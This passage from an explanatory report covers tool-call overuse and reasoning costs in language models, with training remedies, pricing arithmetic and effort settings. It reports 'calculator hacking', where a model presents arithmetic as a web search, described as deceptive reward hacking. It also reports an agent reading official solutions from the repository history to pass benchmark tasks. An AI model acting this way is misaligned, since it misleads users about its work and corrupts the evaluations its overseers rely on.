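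They also varied what share of the training examples with the answer-tag cue were factual questions. On the harder problems, the cue raised the search rate by 11.7 points when that share was 80%, but did not raise it at 70%. They describe this as a possible threshold, though with only one run at each setting, the difference could also be chance. Developers can still look for such links in their own data by checking whether any phrase or format appears almost exclusively in tasks that need a particular tool.

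### Calculator hacking

A stranger kind of unnecessary call in ChatGPT is calculator hacking, which Williams and colleagues tracked. The model does a sum and presents it as a search. The behaviour appeared with GPT-5.1, and they know of no other significant new misalignment in ChatGPT traffic from the GPT-5 models they studied. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists it as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations" and classes it as deceptive. Even if the calculation is correct, a user who believes the model looked something up will trust the answer for the wrong reason.

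The rate more than tripled, from 11.0 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2 to 35.2 for GPT-5.4, although Williams and colleagues had forecast a fall to 1.7. In the system card, OpenAI had taken an earlier round of their simulations as a sign that very significant increases in misaligned behaviour were unlikely.

Williams and colleagues call the behaviour a form of reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the task as intended. That implies some reward favoured it. OpenAI doesn't identify that reward in either document or describe an experiment that tested one, so outsiders don't know the cause.

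### What prompts can do

Telling the model to use tools less is the cheapest remedy, but it also removes calls that the model needs. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* tested several instructions on six Qwen3 and Llama models. With no instruction about when to use tools, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. A prompt that described tools as expensive and asked the models to use them sparingly had these average effects:

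| Tasks | Change in calls per task | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | −0.55 | −6.3 |
| Medium | −0.47 | −7.9 |
| Hard | −0.35 | −11.1 |

The prompt removed fewer calls from hard tasks, but accuracy on those tasks fell almost three times as much per call removed. The milder instruction to use tools "only if necessary" removed only 0.06 calls per task.

Asking the models to consider first whether they needed a tool helped some of them on easy tasks but did more damage on hard ones. Combined with the request to use tools sparingly, it lowered accuracy on hard tasks by 29.3 points. It also broke tool use in both Llama models, which generated text saying they would call a tool but then failed to write a valid call. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 79.5% to 31.2%.

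In the study, Qwen3-4B searched less when the prompt said that tool use was mandatory. On 250 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one article, it made 802 searches under the default prompt and 367 when tool use was mandatory. Its accuracy was 26.0% both times. On 2WikiMultihopQA, a similar set of questions, searches fell from 670 to 312 and accuracy from 36.4% to 36.0%. Perhaps the model treated one search as enough to satisfy the instruction. The wording of a prompt can have the opposite effect to the one its author expects, so developers should count calls under several versions.

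### Preference pairs

Preference tuning can teach a model to favor solutions that use few tool calls. Zeng and colleagues collected 1,024 attempts at each problem in the GSM8K training set. They paired attempts that used no calls or one call with attempts at the same problem that used many, and trained on the pairs with DPO.

This worked much better for ReTool-32B, which had already been trained to use tools, than for Qwen3-8B. ReTool-32B made 82.8% fewer calls, and its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 87.3% to 94.2%. Qwen3-8B made 22.7% fewer calls, and its accuracy rose from 86.1% to 89.6%. On harder problems, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 43.3% to 33.3% on the 2024 AIME and rose from 26.7% to 33.3% on the 2025 AIME. Each of these tests has only 30 problems, so neither change means much.

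Zeng and colleagues present the method as a way to align a model's estimate of what it knows with its real ability. But the results would look much the same if the model had only learned to prefer shorter solutions. The training problems were all at grade-school level and needed few calls, so the pairs gave the model little practice at recognising when a call is worth making.

Preference pairs can also destabilise training. Chen and colleagues built pairs from a search agent's current attempts and trained on them alongside GRPO. The agent did better than with GRPO alone between steps 80 and 140, then collapsed after step 150. They attribute the collapse to the overlap between the two attempts in a pair, which often both contain well-formed searches. DPO lowers the probability of the whole rejected attempt, including those searches, so the model gradually learns to avoid searching. Zeng and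 colleagues trained for a single pass on a fixed set of pairs, which may have prevented this problem.

### How a penalty can suppress needed calls

A flat charge for every call can teach a model to give up on questions that it can answer only by searching. Suppose a model is still learning to search, and GRPO compares eight invented rollouts for a question about an obscure person. Four rollouts search twice, and one of them finds the answer. The other four guess, and all are wrong. A correct answer earns 1 and each search costs 0.2. The table gives the advantage of each rollout:

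| Rollouts | No charge | Charge on every search | Charge only if the answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One searches and is right | +2.65 | +2.14 | +2.65 |
| Three search and are wrong | −0.38 each | −1.03 each | −0.38 each |
| Four guess and are wrong | −0.38 each | +0.24 each | −0.38 each |
| **Total for searching** | **+1.51** | **−0.95** | **+1.51** |

If every search is penalized, the successful rollout gets a reward of 0.6, the three rollouts that searched and failed get −0.4 each, and the guesses get 0. The mean is −0.075, so the wrong guesses score above average and training makes guessing more likely. The successful rollout still gets a large advantage, but the three failures outweigh it. On a question where guessing never works, this penalty discourages searching until searches succeed more than 40% of the time, because the penalty for two searches is 0.4.

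If the penalty applies only to correct answers, the successful rollout gets a reward of 0.6 and the rest get 0. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so the advantages are the same as with no penalty.

Real training runs have failed in much this way. When Tang and colleagues added a fixed penalty for searches, the model searched much less, its accuracy fell below that of the model trained on correctness alone, and training collapsed around step 250. Chen and colleagues tested OTC-PO, a published method that rewards correct answers for using few calls, on Qwen3-4B. On questions that usually need one search, it cut the average from 1.41 to 1.02 searches and left accuracy at about 55%. On questions that need several, it cut the average from 3.16 to 2.06, and accuracy fell from 45.4% to 41.3%.

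The per-call penalty that Zeng and colleagues used avoids the worst of this. A correct answer earns 1 minus 0.05 per call and a wrong answer earns −1, so a correct answer after 16 calls still scores 0.2, far above any wrong one. If a model is right 80% of the time after two calls, the penalty discourages those calls only if they raise its accuracy by less than four percentage points.

On easy questions, even a small penalty for tool calls is enough to discourage them, because GRPO magnifies small differences in reward. If all eight rollouts are correct, and four made one call while the other four made none, the four that made a call get an advantage of −1 and the others get +1.

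Yang and colleagues penalized a tool call only if GPT-5 Nano, given the question and the call, judged that a competent model could have answered without the tool. Each such call carried a penalty of 0.5. After this training, the cues that had triggered searches had almost no effect. The trained model searched on at most 0.3% of the mathematics problems, and its accuracy stayed about the same.

This result is reported only for mathematics problems, which require no search, so a model that had stopped searching altogether would have looked just as good. The judge may also penalise useful calls, because its standard is what a "competent model" needs rather than what the model in training needs. At a penalty of 0.5 per call, a correct answer with two penalised calls earns no more than a wrong one.

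### Training at the edge of the model's knowledge

A better judge of whether a model needs a tool is the model's own record without it. Chen and colleagues' method, agentic knowledge boundary enhancement (AKBE), tests this during training. For each question the model makes 16 attempts with search and eight without. The software then picks one attempt for the model to imitate, depending on whether at least one attempt of each kind was right:

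| With search | Without search | Attempt to imitate | Example from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | The correct one with the fewest searches | Which investor ran the Baupost Group? From memory, the model guessed Warren Buffett. One search led it to Seth Klarman. |
| Right | Right | A correct one without search | Who made the album *Donker Mag*? The model searched, although it could recall Die Antwoord unaided. |
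| Wrong | Right | A correct one without search | Which of two people died later? The search returned someone with a similar surname, and the model confused the two. |
| Wrong | Wrong | None | |

Training minimises a combined loss:

total loss = GRPO loss + 0.05 × imitation loss

The reward itself doesn't change, so no attempt loses points for searching. The weight has to be small, because accuracy fell sharply when Chen and colleagues raised it above 0.2.

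On questions that need several searches, AKBE cut Qwen3-4B's average from 3.16 searches to 2.60 and raised accuracy from 45.4% to 46.8%. The paper's headline accuracy gain of 1.85 points is an average over seven tests, and more than a third of it comes from six extra correct answers on a test of 125 questions. Chen and colleagues also chose each method's best checkpoint by its scores on these same tests. The reduction in searches is therefore more convincing than the accuracy gain.

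Each type of example was also removed in turn. Without the examples of necessary searches, the average fell further, to 2.15, but accuracy dropped to 43.6%, below that of plain GRPO. A model can learn to skip necessary searches, without any penalty, if the examples only show it answering from memory.

AKBE treats a question as known if the model answers it correctly from memory at least once in eight attempts, and then teaches the model to answer it without searching. This test is lenient, because a question that the model gets right only 10% of the time has a 57% chance of passing. Chen and colleagues found that about one in six of the questions that passed had only one correct attempt, though the average was about five.

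The extra attempts don't have to slow training down. Attempts without search are quick, and those with search get shorter as the model searches less. Training steps took 15% less time on average than with plain GRPO.

Tang and colleagues compare attempts with and without search too, but use the result to set the charge. If the model is right often enough without searching, each search costs a fixed amount α. If it is right only when it searches, the charge covers only the surplus:

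charge = α × max(0, searches − fewest searches in any correct attempt)

Questions that fit neither case carry no penalty, and for the rest, the penalty applies only to fully correct answers. The model first trains on answer quality alone. Training adds the penalty once accuracy has stopped improving, when the penalty is less likely to punish the model for searching badly.

Measuring the need for search during training matters because that need changes as the model learns. In Tang and colleagues' preliminary experiments, the share of questions the model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300, so a fixed list of questions that need a search would soon have been out of date.

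The 7B SAAS model averaged 0.97 searches per question and 48.7% accuracy over seven tests. Search-R1, which was trained to search with a reward for correct answers, averaged 1.25 searches and 42.9% accuracy. HiPRAG, which grades individual search steps, was slightly more accurate than SAAS at 49.8% but averaged 2.19 searches. The systems also differ in ways unrelated to how they treat searches, so SAAS's advantage over Search-R1 doesn't measure the effect of the search penalty alone.

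### Reading necessity from internal states

The classifier from *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* can also control tool calls without changing the model's weights. It uses the model's internal state at the end of the prompt to estimate the probability that the model needs a tool. If the probability is below a chosen threshold, the software starts the model's reply with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." If it is above the threshold, the reply starts with a statement that the model needs a tool. The model continues from there and can still do the opposite. The classifier adds less than a millisecond.

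With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier cut calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 points on average. The cuts were selective, as accuracy on hard tasks fell by only 0.8 points, compared with 11.1 for the prompt that asked for sparing use. The classifier also worked better than asking the model whether it could manage without a tool. At about 0.76 calls per task, Qwen3-4B scored 90.4% with the classifier and 87.1% with its own yes-or-no answers.

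The average doesn't show how much the models differed. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 79.5% to 69.7%, while Llama-3.3-70B rose from 83.1% to 88.3%. Both Llama models often ignored the opening sentence. Forcing the reply format gave the software more control, but with the threshold at 0.5 it lowered the larger model's accuracy to 56.0%.

The case for the classifier is weaker on real search questions. On HotpotQA, a version trained on similar questions cut Qwen3-4B's searches from 802 to 404 and raised accuracy from 26.0% to 28.8%. The 2.8-point gain amounts to seven questions out of 250, and the researchers picked the best threshold after seeing the results on these questions. The prompt that made tool use mandatory cut searches to 367 without lowering accuracy.

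Fine-tuning on the same information was less effective. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B to imitate direct answers on tasks it could solve alone and tool use on the rest. Accuracy rose from 89.2% to 91.3%, but the number of tool calls didn't fall, even with 6,000 examples instead of 900.

### Choosing a remedy

The table shows how each remedy changed accuracy and the number of calls per task. Only rows that use the same test are directly comparable.

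| Remedy | Models and test | Calls | Accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for sparing use | Six models, When2Tool | −0.46 | −8.4 |
| Classifier with opening sentence | Six models, When2Tool | −0.48 | −1.7 |
| Preference pairs | ReTool-32B, GSM8K | −2.0 | +6.9 |
| Charge on correct answers only | Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K and AIME | −3.4 | −1.1 |
| OTC-PO | Qwen3-4B, questions needing several searches | −1.10 | −4.1 |
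| AKBE | Qwen3-4B, questions needing several searches | −0.56 | +1.4 |
| SAAS, compared with Search-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B, seven search tests | −0.28 | +5.8 |

For developers who train their own agent, the simplest change with good evidence behind it is to teach the agent to use the tool well first, then add a small penalty for tool calls that applies only when the answer is correct, although the evidence comes from mathematics with a Python interpreter. For search agents, AKBE or SAAS is worth the extra work, because searches are more likely than calculations to be necessary for some questions and useless for others. Both methods need questions whose answers a program can check.

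**If you can run the model but not retrain it,** you could try the classifier with practice tasks from your own product. It worked fairly well with as few as 90 labelled tasks. The Llama-3.1-8B results are a reason to test it separately on each model.

If you can only change the prompt, it helps to compare several wordings and score easy and hard tasks separately. A wording may remove calls that hard tasks need, and an average over mostly easy tasks can hide this.

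None of these remedies directly addresses calculator hacking, because the number of calls may look normal and part of the problem is that the model misleads the user about what it did. Developers can detect it by comparing the tool log with the reply, for example by flagging replies that imply a web search when the model used the browser only for arithmetic.

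## How to measure what reasoning costs

Tool calls appear in a log, but providers often hide reasoning, so a developer may see only a token count and a charge. To judge whether the reasoning was worth the money, the developer needs to know what it cost and how much worse the answers would have been with less of it.

### The bill for one request

Providers charge different prices for the text that goes into a model and the text that comes out. They also give a discount on cached input, which is text they have recently processed and stored, such as a long set of instructions that every request repeats. The cost of one request is

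cost = fresh input × fresh price + cached input × cached price + reasoning × output price + answer × output price

*The Coordination Tax and the Heterogeneity Dividend* (2026) lists the October 2026 price of Claude Opus 5.5 as $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Suppose a customer-service program sends it a question along with long instructions, and cached input costs a tenth as much as fresh input:

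| Invented request | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 2,000 | $4.00 | $0.0080 |
| Cached input | 8,000 | $0.40 | $0.0032 |
| Reasoning | 3,000 | $20.00 | $0.0600 |
| Answer | 100 | $20.00 | $0.0020 |
| **Total** | **13,100** | | **$0.0732** |

Reasoning makes up 23% of the tokens and 82% of the cost. The answer the customer reads costs a fifth of a cent, so asking for shorter answers would save almost nothing. Opus 5.5 never shows its reasoning tokens in the response, and customers can't switch its reasoning off.

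Providers count tokens in different ways. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a comparison of models on legal documents, subtracts cached tokens from the input total reported for OpenAI's Terra model before applying the full price, because that total includes them. The reported output total already includes reasoning tokens. In the example above, such a report would show 10,000 input tokens, 8,000 cached tokens, 3,100 output tokens and 3,000 reasoning tokens. A developer who treated these as four separate quantities would calculate a cost of $0.165, more than twice the real cost. If a provider counts cached input separately from the rest, subtracting it would understate the cost.

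Models from different companies split the same text into different numbers of tokens, so dollars per task are easier to compare than tokens. The safest figure to use is the amount the provider charged. In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) calculated the cost of each call from its token counts, then checked the totals against the providers' account balances to the nearest cent.

### What switching reasoning on buys

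The simplest way to measure the value of reasoning is to run the same model with and without it. Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026) did this with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*. With reasoning, the model got 77.1% of questions right and used an average of 8,728 tokens, compared with 53.0% and 1,943 tokens without it.

token multiplier = 8,728 ÷ 1,943 ≈ 4.5

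extra tokens per point gained = (8,728 − 1,943) ÷ (77.1 − 53.0) ≈ 282

The second figure is easy to misread because the model spends those 282 tokens on every question. Over 100 questions, it uses 678,500 extra tokens to get about 24 more right, or roughly 28,000 tokens for each additional correct answer. Without reasoning, it uses about 3,700 tokens per correct answer. At Opus 5.5's output price, 28,000 tokens cost 56 cents. At Claude Haiku 5.5's price of $0.50 per million output tokens, they cost 1.4 cents. Whether either amount is worth paying depends on the value of a correct answer.

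An on-off comparison gives the average value of the extra tokens, but the first thousand can differ greatly in value from the last. In the same paper's main tests, training the Qwen model to reason more briefly reduced its average from 6,132 tokens to 2,026, while its accuracy went from 62.4% to 62.3%. Most of the original tokens were probably unnecessary, although the training may also have made the model better at mathematics.

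It is therefore more useful to compare neighbouring effort settings. Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), in *The Reasoning Tax*, report how accuracy changed when several models moved to a higher setting, along with a score that divides the change in accuracy by the token multiplier. Dividing the accuracy change by that score recovers the approximate multiplier:

| Model and test | Change in effort | Accuracy (points) | Tokens |
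|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, competition mathematics (AIME) | Medium to extra high | +2.3 | × 2.3 |
| GPT-5.2, general knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | Medium to extra high | +1.5 | × 5.9 |
| GPT-5.2, programming (LiveCodeBench) | Medium to extra high | −0.5 | × 3.3 |
| GPT-5.5, graduate-level science (GPQA) | High to extra high | +0.3 | × 1.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPQA | High to maximum | −1.7 | × 2.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, expert questions (HLE) | High to maximum | +2.4 | × 1.6 |

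GPQA has 198 questions, so a change of 0.3 points is less than one question and 1.7 points is about three. The increases in tokens are much clearer than the changes in accuracy.

Wani and colleagues propose the Token Economy Score, which divides the gain in points by the multiple of tokens used, to judge when reasoning is worthwhile. They set the break-even point at 1, so a gain of five points justifies using five times as many tokens. The Qwen model would score 24.1 ÷ 4.5, or about 5.4. But for the same gain, a fivefold increase from 100 tokens gets the same score as one from 2,000, although the first adds 400 tokens and the second 8,000. A developer with a budget should use the number of extra tokens or, better still, their cost in dollars.

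### Reasoning's share of the bill

Wani and colleagues, who work for the computer maker Lenovo, also calculated how much of each bill goes to reasoning:

reasoning cost share = cost of reasoning tokens ÷ total cost

In their data on seven benchmarks, reasoning's median share of the bill was 94.7% for models with reasoning switched on, and some models exceeded 99%. These benchmarks mostly have short prompts and often need only a short answer, so there is little else to pay for. The share would be lower for a chatbot that reads long documents or writes long reports. Raising the effort setting from high to extra high increased GPT-5.5's share on GPQA from 76.7% to 85.5%. If the rest of the bill stayed the same, the total rose by about 61% for the 0.3-point gain in the table.

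Lenovo sells servers, and the paper also argues that running models on owned hardware can cost 2 to 26 times less than using a cloud service. That calculation assumes the hardware stays busy. The reasoning share doesn't depend on this argument, because Wani and colleagues calculated it from token counts and published cloud prices.

Coding agents have a different pattern. An agent calls the model many times in one task, and each call includes the history of the earlier ones. If the first call has C input tokens and each call adds g tokens to the history, N calls use

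total input = N × C + g × N × (N − 1) ÷ 2

Once the history is much longer than the original prompt, doubling the number of calls roughly quadruples the total input. Caching makes this input cheaper but doesn't stop it from growing.

Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, measured the bills of GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks. They looked only at tasks that the model solved at every effort level:

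| GPT-5.6 Sol, average per task | Low effort | Extra-high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 14.7 | 28.4 |
| Input cost | $0.17 | $0.60 |
| Output cost, including reasoning | $0.10 | $0.64 |
| Total cost | $0.27 | $1.24 |

Output therefore accounted for 37% of the cost at low effort and 52% at extra high effort. Input tokens usually far outnumber output tokens in this kind of work, but output tokens cost more. In the invented Opus example, one output token costs as much as 50 cached input tokens, so an agent that reads 50 cached tokens for every token it writes would spend the same amount on cached input and output.

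Reducing an agent's reasoning can raise its total cost, which a count of reasoning tokens alone would miss. On tasks that the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, it averaged 5.4 calls at low effort and 21.5 with reasoning off. Its input cost per task rose from $0.0021 to $0.0258, and its total cost was 4.58 times as high with reasoning off.

### Why price per token misleads

A model with a low price per token can still be expensive if it uses many tokens. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, ran eight models on 11,872 questions from nine benchmarks and compared their list prices with what they actually cost. As the list price, they added the prices of a million input tokens and a million output tokens. The table shows five of the models, with reasoning's share calculated from their reported costs:

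| Model | List price | Total cost of all questions | Reasoning's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | $3.50 | $643 | 97% |
| Kimi K2.5 | $3.60 | $290 | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $14.00 | $1,169 | 94% |
| GPT-5.2 | $15.75 | $527 | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $30.00 | $768 | 79% |

Gemini 3 Flash cost 22% more to run than GPT-5.2, even though its list price was 78% lower. On one question, about a probability in a lottery where players pick four numbers out of ten, both models reached the right answer by the same method and wrote answers of similar length. But GPT-5.2 used 461 reasoning tokens and Gemini used 11,749. GPT-5.2's reply cost about 1.4 cents at $14 per million output tokens, and Gemini's cost about 3.7 cents at $3 per million.

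Chen and colleagues compared every pair of models on every benchmark. In 55 of the 252 comparisons (21.8%), the model with the lower list price cost more to run. The largest reversal was on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, where Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Claude Haiku 4.5. But 25 of the 55 reversals involve Haiku, the only model that ran without extended reasoning. Those 25 show that reasoning adds to the cost, but not that reasoning models have misleading prices.

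Among the seven models that did reason, the model with the lower list price cost more to run in 30 of 189 comparisons (16%). Just over half of these reversals come from two pairs with almost the same list price, Gemini 3 Flash with Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.2. Flash and Kimi charge the same for output. When list prices differed by 50% or more, reversals occurred in 14 of 171 comparisons (8%). A large difference in list price is therefore a better guide than the headline figure suggests, but the exceptions can be expensive. On MMLU-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash cost 6.2 times as much as GPT-5.2, despite its lower list price.

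Chen and colleagues tested whether reasoning caused the reversals by recalculating every bill as if reasoning tokens were free. The average number of reversals per benchmark fell from 6.1 to 1.8. They also report that the rank correlation between list price and cost rose from 0.563 to 0.873, but this is the same result restated, because that correlation depends only on the number of reversed pairs.

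A May 2026 revision of the paper includes tasks for agents. Chen and colleagues now find reversals in 32% of comparisons and name the number of interaction turns as a second major cause. Gemini 3 Flash's list price was 80% below that of GPT-5.4, but its actual cost was 38% higher. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*, which analyzed older models, found that models with downloadable weights used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones, which sometimes cancelled out their lower price per token.

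The best way to compare models is to run a sample of real requests on each and add up the charges. The sample has to be fairly large, since the same request can cost very different amounts from one run to the next. Chen and colleagues ran each of 60 competition problems six times. The amount of reasoning on the same problem varied by a factor of up to 9.7 for GPT-5 Mini, 2.9 for GPT-5.2 and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash. Prompt length hardly helped to predict the cost. Predictions based on the five most similar earlier questions had an average error 23% lower than always guessing the model's average cost.

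The sample also needs grades. Chen and colleagues compare costs whether or not the answers are right, and a cheap model that often fails may not be cheap. Moon instead divides the total cost by the number of correct answers:

cost per correct answer = cost of all calls ÷ number of correct answers

The cost per correct answer is the total cost of all answers divided by the number of correct ones. The total includes wrong and empty answers because the customer pays for them too. On 30 competition problems at default settings, GPT-5.6 Terra got 28 right at 2.5 cents per correct answer, and Claude Fable 5 got all 30 right at 21.6 cents. Fable's two additional correct answers cost about $2.89 each, which is a lot for homework but little for an engineering calculation, so the better choice depends on the task.

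### Effort settings and the price

Reasoning effort changes the number of tokens a model uses, so the setting affects the price. Defaults differ between models. According to documentation that Moon collected in July 2026, the GPT-5.6 models default to medium effort, while Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 default to high. Claude Opus 4.8 also defaults to high effort, but with its thinking mode off. A comparison of models "at default settings" may therefore compare quite different amounts of reasoning.

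Moon tested whether explicitly setting effort to high gives different results from omitting the setting, which is equivalent according to the documentation. Sonnet 5 attempted each of 30 problems from the 2026 AIME five times under each condition. Calls cost an average of 8.0 cents with the explicit setting and 7.0 cents without it, a difference of 1.03 cents (95% interval 0.20 to 1.97). Sonnet 5 answered 139 of 150 attempts correctly with the explicit setting and 137 without it, a difference well within the range of chance.

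Both settings were nominally high, so this experiment doesn't measure the cost of higher effort. It also isn't strong evidence that the explicit setting carries a hidden extra cost. The median costs were almost the same, at 4.2 and 4.1 cents, so the difference in average cost came mainly from a few expensive calls. On one problem, Sonnet usually gave a quick wrong answer for less than a tenth of a cent, but once, with the explicit setting, it worked out the right answer for 39 cents. That call accounts for about a quarter of the average difference. The explicit request also came first in every pair, so changing server conditions could have contributed.

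Sun and colleagues varied the effort level for eight models on four benchmarks. On tasks that a model solved at every level, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest, though most increases were smaller. On Terminal-Bench, which tests agents working at a command line, going from low to extra-high effort multiplied the cost by 2.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and by 3.0 for Claude Sonnet 5.

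Spending more on those tasks produced no additional successes, but a user can't know beforehand which tasks will be easy. At higher effort, agents often solved more tasks overall, though they also failed some they had solved at lower effort. Each agent attempted each task only once per effort level, so some of these gains and losses are due to chance.

Some of the apparent benefit of higher effort also came from looking up the answers. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, the project's history can contain the official solution. GPT-5.6 Sol read that solution on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Calculating cost per solved task from the original version would therefore make high effort look like better value than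 it is.

One way to avoid choosing in advance is to start at the lowest effort and try again at the highest only if a check shows that the first attempt failed. If c_low and c_high are the costs of one attempt and f is the share of tasks that fail at low effort, this is cheaper than always using high effort when

c_low + f × c_high < c_high, or f < 1 − c_low ÷ c_high

With Sol's costs of $0.27 and $1.24, the method saves money if low effort fails on fewer than 78% of tasks. Those costs come from tasks the model could solve easily, so the threshold may differ for harder tasks.

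On Terminal-Bench, the method raised Sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut its cost by 17.4% compared with always using the top setting. All eight models succeeded more often, but four cost more. The median saving was 25.3% on AIME and 41.5% on GPQA. The method gives the model a second attempt after a failure, though, while the fixed setting allows only one attempt. Some of the improvement may come from the retry, and a fairer test would let the top setting try again too. The method also needs a reliable check, such as software tests, and many everyday requests don't have one.

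Long reasoning also costs the user time. Sun and colleagues estimate

full cost = provider's charge + hourly wage × output tokens ÷ (3,600 × tokens per second)

One estimate of the full cost values the user's waiting time at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour. At 100 tokens per second, an output of 10,000 tokens takes 100 seconds, which is worth 93 cents. At Opus 5.5's price, the tokens cost 20 cents. For GPT-5.6 Terra on Terminal-Bench, waiting made up more than 80% of the estimated full cost at every setting compared. The estimate assumes that the user does nothing else while waiting, which is reasonable for a short chat but not for an agent that works unattended for an hour.

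### Measuring wasted tokens

None of these costs is a measure of waste, since some expensive reasoning is necessary. *ThoughtTerminator* (2025), a paper on overthinking, uses the shortest successful attempt at a question as the standard and treats spending above it as waste. For one question, this gives

waste = average tokens per attempt − tokens in the shortest correct attempt

If a model solves a problem three times, using 800, 2,000 and 3,200 tokens, the average is 2,000 and the waste is 1,200. The measure is easy to calculate and adjusts to the difficulty of each question. It helps find questions where a model's solutions are sometimes short and sometimes very long, but it has several weaknesses as an estimate of how many tokens could be saved.

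The shortest correct attempt may have succeeded by luck. Suppose a model answers correctly 70% of the time with 500 tokens and 95% of the time with 2,000. The measure counts 1,500 tokens of every long attempt as waste, although they raise the chance of a correct answer by 25 percentage points. As with tool checks, longer reasoning should be judged by whether the improvement over many questions justifies the extra tokens.

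A very short correct answer may also come from memory. In Moon's preliminary tests, Sonnet 5 at low effort correctly answered two problems from the 2025 AIME with about 10 output tokens each, too few to show any working. On the problems in the same positions in the newer 2026 contest, it used 755 and 1,627 tokens. If it remembered the 2025 answers from training, using a 10-token success as the baseline would make nearly all actual reasoning about those problems look wasteful.

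The result also depends on the number of attempts. If correct attempts are spread evenly between 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, the shortest of four will average 1,400 tokens and the shortest of sixteen about 1,120. The measured waste rises from 600 tokens to about 880, although the model hasn't changed. Comparing models therefore requires the same number of attempts for each.

The measure can't be calculated for a question that the model never solves, because there is no shortest correct attempt. A model may waste the most tokens on these questions. A developer can report the tokens used on them separately.

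For decisions about how much reasoning to buy, a better approach is to run the same questions at several effort levels or token limits and calculate the extra cost of each additional correct answer:

marginal cost = increase in total cost ÷ increase in correct answers

In the example where accuracy rises from 70% to 95%, each additional correct answer takes 1,500 ÷ 0.25 = 6,000 extra tokens. The developer can then decide whether a correct answer is worth that many tokens. If accuracy doesn't improve, all the extra tokens are wasted for that set of questions.

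### The falling cost of a given score

The price of a fixed level of performance is falling fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of research at Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA cost about $0.30 per question with an OpenAI reasoning model. Less than 18 months later, it cost $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna.

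Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* gives the threshold as 81.25% of questions correct. This agrees with the other figure, 75%, if Epoch adjusted for guessing. On a test with four choices per question, guessing gets 25% right on average, and 81.25% is three quarters of the way from 25% to 100%.

Because these figures measure cost per question, they include the cost of reasoning tokens. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, based on prices per token, found declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score falls 5- to 10-fold a year, and attributes about 3-fold a year to better algorithms. This decline is slower than the one in Epoch's newer estimate.

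The rate of decline also depends on the task and on how recently models first reached the score. Roodman and Bye found that costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold a year on game-based puzzles. The cost of a newly reached score fell at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. They also warn that benchmark costs are an imperfect guide to what customers pay for real work, which can include retries, long histories and human checks.

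The decline in cost per score follows the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, so a customer who always buys the newest model at its highest effort may never see their bill fall. For the tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every setting on SWE-Bench Pro, choosing extra-high effort over low multiplied the cost by about 4.5. At a 13-fold annual decline, that choice cancels about seven months of the decline. The most extreme case that Sun and colleagues found, a factor of 42, would cancel nearly a year and a half.

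## Why reasoning grows too long and how to shorten it

Reasoning models write long traces partly because long traces help them reach correct answers. A reward for correct answers reinforces rechecking and backtracking when these catch mistakes, and does not penalize them when they don't. Shortening the traces therefore saves money on some problems but reduces accuracy on others.

In *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025) ran Qwen3-235B with reasoning off and on. The table gives the model's accuracy in percent and the average number of words it wrote.

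| Problems | Accuracy, off → on | Words, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| First-grade arithmetic | 97.4 → 100.0 | 47 → 320 |
| Grade-school word problems (GSM8K) | 74.8 → 91.5 | 118 → 1,022 |
| Date calculations, level 1 | 95.9 → 99.4 | 71 → 261 |
| Date calculations, level 3 | 32.2 → 52.5 | 309 → 2,486 |
| Date calculations, level 5 | 8.7 → 45.4 | 324 → 3,336 |

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, reasoning helped most on the hardest date problems, where each percentage point gained took about 82 extra words, compared with 107 in first-grade arithmetic. This seems to contradict their conclusion that reasoning is worthwhile only in a narrow middle range of difficulty. They base that conclusion on the model still failing most of the hardest date problems.

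In experiments with Qwen3 models, *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that reasoning length matters mainly on questions that a model solves in more than 25% and at most 75% of its attempts. On those questions, accuracy was highest near the average length of the correct attempts. Part of this pattern is automatic, since correct attempts cluster around their own average. An attempt may also run very long because the model was already failing to solve the question, so cutting it short wouldn't necessarily make the answer correct.

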